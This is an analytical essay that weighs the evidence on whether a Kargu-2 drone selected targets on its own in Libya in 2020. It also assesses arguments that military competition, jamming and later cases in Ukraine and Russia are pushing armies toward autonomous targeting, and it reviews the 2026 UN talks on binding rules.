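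He did not think an attack was wrong just because no human approved the final target. Many existing weapons strike people without anyone supervising the moment of impact. He asked why a drone that could select fighters and leave civilians unharmed would be less humane than artillery, which kills people in large numbers and causes more incidental harm. The Red Cross objected in its August 2021 statement that sensors and software effectively replace human decisions about life and death. The two sides disagree about whether human judgement before launch is enough, or whether someone must also judge the particular person about to be attacked.

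Nasu's question matters more to the people under attack than whether the attack was the first autonomous one, but it is no easier to answer for Libya. A lawyer assessing a Kargu-2 strike would need to know which mode the drone was in, what its software could recognise and who was on the road. The Panel provided none of this information, and Nasu said he was not judging the legality of the attacks in Libya.

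Elke Schwarz, who is affiliated with the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told The Verge that arguments about definitions were "slippery and political", and that it would be better to ask what particular systems do and how they do it.

Bode and Watts studied 24 loitering munitions. Of these, 14 could target people, and manufacturers advertised 18 for use in populated areas. The study concluded that it "remains unclear" whether anyone had used the Kargu-2 in an autonomous mode in Libya. In a shorter article for a Red Cross blog, Bode and Watts (2023) overstated the Panel's account when they wrote that it had described GNA forces attacking with the drone "without human supervision or intervention".

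The same article, however, identifies a weakness in Güleryüz's defence that remains even if he was telling the truth. Soldiers under pressure may trust a machine's suggestions uncritically, and they may not know enough about the situation to doubt them. If the software marks a truck as military and the soldier has only a few seconds to respond, pressing the button may add little human judgement. The drone would have searched and the soldier would have approved the attack, as Güleryüz described, but the software would have made most of the decision. Bode and Watts had no evidence about how operators in Libya used the drone. Much of the public information on loitering munitions comes from their manufacturers, and a product description cannot show how carefully a soldier checked the screen.

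## Whether the case shows competition removing humans from targeting

Some writers on AI risk treat Libya as an early example of a larger change in war. They argue that competition between armies will gradually lead them to stop having people choose targets, even if no government wants that result. An autonomous attack in Libya would support this argument only if competition was the reason a machine chose the target.

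### From jamming to autonomous target selection

The argument that competition removes humans from targeting often starts with jamming. Suppose an army steers its drones manually and its enemy learns to jam the data link. Drones that can finish an attack without the link will then hit more targets, so the army switches to terminal guidance, in which a soldier marks the target and the drone steers itself to it. The enemy does the same. Both sides now have a reason to jam from further away, so that the link fails before a soldier can mark a target. If they succeed, only drones that select their own targets can still attack.

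In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, Grey and Segerie (2025) argue that speed and cost also push armies towards automation. In simulated dogfights run by DARPA, a US military research agency, an AI system consistently beat an experienced F-16 pilot with manoeuvres too fast and precise for a human. Cheap drones can be deployed in large numbers, but one person can control only one at a time. When one country gains such weapons, they argue, others feel they must match them and may neglect safety testing. This could lead to automated warfare "even if no single actor intends that outcome".

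Outsiders might not notice the change. If autonomy is just a software setting, as Kallenborn suggested, an army could switch a drone from finding targets for human approval to selecting them autonomously with an update that removes the confirmation step. The drone would look the same, and the government could still say that a human was "in the loop". *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) argues that this phrase is already losing its meaning and increasingly describes someone who presses a "go" button with little insight into what the weapon is doing.

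The argument is weakest where it moves from terminal guidance to autonomous target selection. Terminal guidance already protects the last stretch of an attack from jamming. An army gains from also removing the soldier who selects the target only if the radio link tends to fail before the soldier can mark one, or if the army has more drones than its soldiers can supervise. Evidence that jamming has led armies to adopt terminal guidance therefore supports only the part of the argument about terminal guidance.

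### How writers on AI risk describe Libya

Grey and Segerie treat machine targeting in Libya as established. They write that autonomous drones tracked and attacked retreating forces there in 2021, and call this "one of the first documented cases" of such weapons "making targeting decisions without direct human control". The year is wrong, because the fighting took place in 2020 and the Panel reported on it in 2021. More seriously, the Panel, which they cite, did not document a single strike in which a Kargu-2 chose its target. In the same paragraph, they also cite Bode and Watts, who had concluded that it was unclear whether anyone had used the drone autonomously in Libya.

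Simmons-Edler and colleagues, more carefully, write only that the Kargu-2 "was deployed on battlefields in Libya", and add that governments and manufacturers are often vague about whether anyone has used autonomous modes in combat. But they also credit the drone with identifying and targeting particular people by facial recognition, without an operator's involvement. This goes further than STM's own claims about facial recognition.

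Their main worry is that weapons that replace soldiers make wars politically easier to start, because fewer of the attacker's own people die. This could happen even if a person approved every target, so the worry does not depend on how the Kargu-2 chose its targets.

### Libya as a test of the argument

Libya provides little evidence that jamming made the GNA's side use autonomy. Majumdar Roy Choudhury and colleagues described the GNA's side jamming the drones and air defences of Haftar's forces. The Panel did not mention jamming by Haftar's forces or their Russian allies in its account of the fighting or its tables of arms transfers. The anti-drone gun in those tables is a commercial model from the Chinese company Dahua. Guns of this kind usually jam a drone's radio signals, but the Panel did not report that anyone had fired this one at a Kargu-2.

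Jamming in Libya also cannot explain the drone's design, because STM was advertising "fire-and-forget" attacks in 2018, before Haftar's forces attacked Tripoli. At most, the jamming could have led a soldier to use a function the drone already had.

It is also impossible to tell how much the GNA gained from the Kargu-2. The Panel credited the GNA's success to a range of Turkish support, from air defences to artillery. Even if the Kargu-2 had made a large difference, terminal guidance could have produced the same advantage.

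The Panel's tables also don't show Haftar's backers copying the drone. The transfers to Haftar's forces after 27 May 2020, when the Panel identified the Kargu-2, include a tank upgrade, mines, an air defence radar and artillery, but no loitering munitions. The Panel did record the United States acquiring a weapon through a programme for studying other countries' equipment and later taking it out of Libya, but that weapon was a Pantsir that GNA forces had captured. The Panel's investigation ended in January 2021, so it could not have recorded any copying after that.

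The Libya case is a better example of how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a weapon is operating autonomously than of competition removing humans from targeting. But if someone treats official silence or denial as a sign of hidden autonomy, no evidence could refute their argument.

The case does show how easily a state can supply advanced weapons despite an embargo. On 10 June 2020, ships from IRINI, the European Union's naval operation off Libya, tried three times to inspect the cargo ship *Cirkin*. According to the Panel, three Turkish frigates prevented this by claiming the ship was under their protection. The *Cirkin* unloaded in secrecy at Misrata the next day, while the port was closed to other commercial traffic. The Panel did not say that Kargu-2s were on board. But inspectors who cannot search a ship have little chance of examining the software on the weapons it carries.

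Money may have mattered as much as military rivalry. The Panel found letters from 2019 in which GNA officials requested transfers to SSTEK, a Turkish arms group, including one of €169.9 million. The payments were almost certainly for military equipment, though the letters do not link them to the Kargu-2. A government that wants to sell weapons has a reason to spread them even if it does not fear falling behind a rival.

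### Jamming and terminal guidance in Ukraine

The war between Russia and Ukraine provides much better evidence about the effects of jamming. In the Norwegian article *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* ("Jamming is forcing the development of AI drones in Ukraine"), Valle (2026) reported in June that people still flew the drones towards their targets, and that neural networks then recognised objects and steered the drones over the last stretch.

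Ukrainian reports from the following months describe the same trend. 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026) cites Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment, on the growing use of drones that can complete a mission after Russian jamming cuts the link. In October, LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо. Куди йде автономність дронів* (2026) reported growing use of drones with AI and discussed why jamming might become less effective against them.

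Russia has been developing similar technology. Its Lancet loitering munition tracks targets with a small computer made by the American company Nvidia. According to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, Ukraine's former commander in chief singled out the Lancet as particularly hard to defend against.

An analyst in a drone regiment has reasons to praise the regiment's weapons, but the explanation is plausible. The evidence from Ukraine therefore supports the claims that jamming encourages autonomy and that both sides adopt it. In the attacks Valle described, however, a soldier still chose what to hit.

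Grey and Segerie quote a Ukrainian commander as saying his side "already conduct fully robotic operations without human intervention". It is unclear from this phrase who chose the targets, or whether the operations were attacks. A drone that flew a reconnaissance route without a pilot would also fit the description.

### Later cases of autonomous target selection

The 2024 attack by ten fully autonomous Ukrainian drones, which a drone maker described to *New Scientist*, is a stronger candidate than Libya. Toggweiler's *Ukraine* and Шподарева's *Без оператора і без зв’язку* (2026) both describe it as a test. The test suggests Ukraine saw a possible advantage in letting drones choose targets. It is weaker evidence that competition made this normal practice, since Valle reported two years later that people were still flying the drones to their targets.

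In another case, a small Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, in southern Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), the drone was heading for a petrol station but crashed into a wall, and its debris killed them. Ukrainian investigators who examined the wreckage from this and several other attacks believe they can prove that Russia is letting AI choose the final target.

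The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises reporting by *The New York Times*, adds that operators had directed the drone towards a specific place. If the investigators are right, this was autonomous target selection, because the software chose what to hit. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) describes the drone as "guided entirely" by AI, but people still chose where to send it.

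The drone carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, notes that the minicomputer is not sold in Russia but is available through resale markets. The computer alone does not show how the drone chose its target, since the Lancet uses an older Nvidia model for tracking. The Ukrainian conclusion therefore depends on what else the investigators found, and Ukraine is not neutral. Still, the investigators could compare wreckage from several attacks, while the Panel reported no examination of a Kargu-2 from Libya.

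The case fits the competition argument, because a drone flying into a defended city is likely to lose its data link. But The Insider and Meduza both call the system experimental, and experiments do not show that Russian forces in general have stopped choosing their targets. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Associated Press, via ABC News, November 2026) reported that, according to activists, armies had used independently attacking drones in a few instances. It added that the drones had not been widely deployed. Activists campaigning for a treaty have no obvious reason to understate the use of these weapons.

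### Why commanders may want to keep control

In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) worries that battlefield incentives will "completely push aside human targeting". Valle is more sceptical, describing full autonomy as perhaps technically possible but hardly desirable for armies.

One reason for a commander to agree with Valle is the risk of hitting friendly forces. The Pantsir that the United States later acquired illustrates this risk. According to the Panel, GNA forces captured it almost intact on 18 May 2020, during the period when Kargu-2s may have been attacking Haftar's forces. An armed group took it to Zuwarah, and it later went to an airport in Tripoli. A drone searching for anything that looked like a Pantsir could not have detected that this one had been captured. A soldier who had heard about the capture could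 have stopped an attack on it.

Commanders can reduce this risk by sending autonomous drones only to areas where they have no troops, but this does not make the software reliable. It may still mistake a dummy vehicle for a real one and waste the drone, and LB.ua discussed whether decoys could mislead AI guidance. Another reason to keep a link to an operator is the legal duty to call off an attack if the target turns out not to be military.

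Some armies may care less about these risks. UNIDIR predicted that the earliest users would be those willing to try "highly imperfect weapons" with little concern for the harm to others, rather than the rich and generally cautious states that lead in the technology. It saw Libya as proof that people would use the technology whether or not it was ready. "Proof" is too strong, because UNIDIR had no record of how the drones performed and only inferred that they were unreliable. The prediction is plausible for a force like the GNA's, though Russia, a major military power, may now be an early user too.

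In another version of the competition argument, people stay involved but decide less and less. Grey and Segerie give the example of Lavender, an Israeli system that scores people in Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Officers reportedly set the score above which the system can mark someone as a target. Jamming plays no part in this, and the officers are still formally in charge. Large numbers of drones could have a similar effect. The operator who launched 20 Kargus at the Turkish exercise in May 2026 could not have examined each target for long if all the drones had found one at once.

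This version is more convincing than one in which armies remove people from targeting, because commanders can keep the power to stop an attack. But the Libyan case provides no evidence for it, because the Panel did not describe how operators there approved their targets.

### Libya and the UN talks on binding rules

UNIDIR saw the uncertainty about Libya as a reason to make rules, writing in 2021 that it was "impossible to say" whether the attack had crossed the threshold to autonomous weapons, "and that's exactly the point". A treaty that bans "autonomy" would be hard to enforce if inspectors could not tell which weapons had it, even after taking one apart. UNIDIR wanted states to work out how rules could cover weapons between automatic and autonomous, and how to certify that such weapons are reliable. This is a better use of the case than citing it as a first autonomous attack, because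 the argument holds whichever mode the Kargu-2 was in.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose requiring governments and manufacturers to disclose how autonomous their weapons are. The Libya case suggests this would be hard to enforce, because Turkey did not give the Panel detailed answers even about which weapons it had delivered.

The Red Cross objects on principle to autonomous weapons that target people, so its proposals would be just as relevant if a soldier had approved every Kargu-2 strike in Libya.

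States discuss such rules mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries. Its members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. UNIDIR had hoped for answers in time for the convention's December 2021 review, but states were still debating whether to start negotiations when the next review conference met in Geneva in November 2026.

Countries had made some progress that September. Le Poidevin (2026) reported doubts that they would agree on anything on the last day of a preparatory meeting, in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*. They then accepted a non-binding text that could lead to rules, according to The News International's *128 countries agree on framework for global rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

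Before the November conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for launching them. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 governments in favour of binding rules. On 21 November, however, the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding. In its statement on the outcome, the Red Cross regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", but conceded that it could be viewed either favourably or unfavourably.

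ABC News reported that campaigners blamed Russia in particular for obstructing the talks, and that both Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop these weapons. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that most states favoured a binding agreement while those with the technology were reluctant. This is clearer evidence of military competition than anything the Panel recorded about the Kargu-2, but a government that refuses a ban to keep its options open may still require its soldiers to choose the targets.
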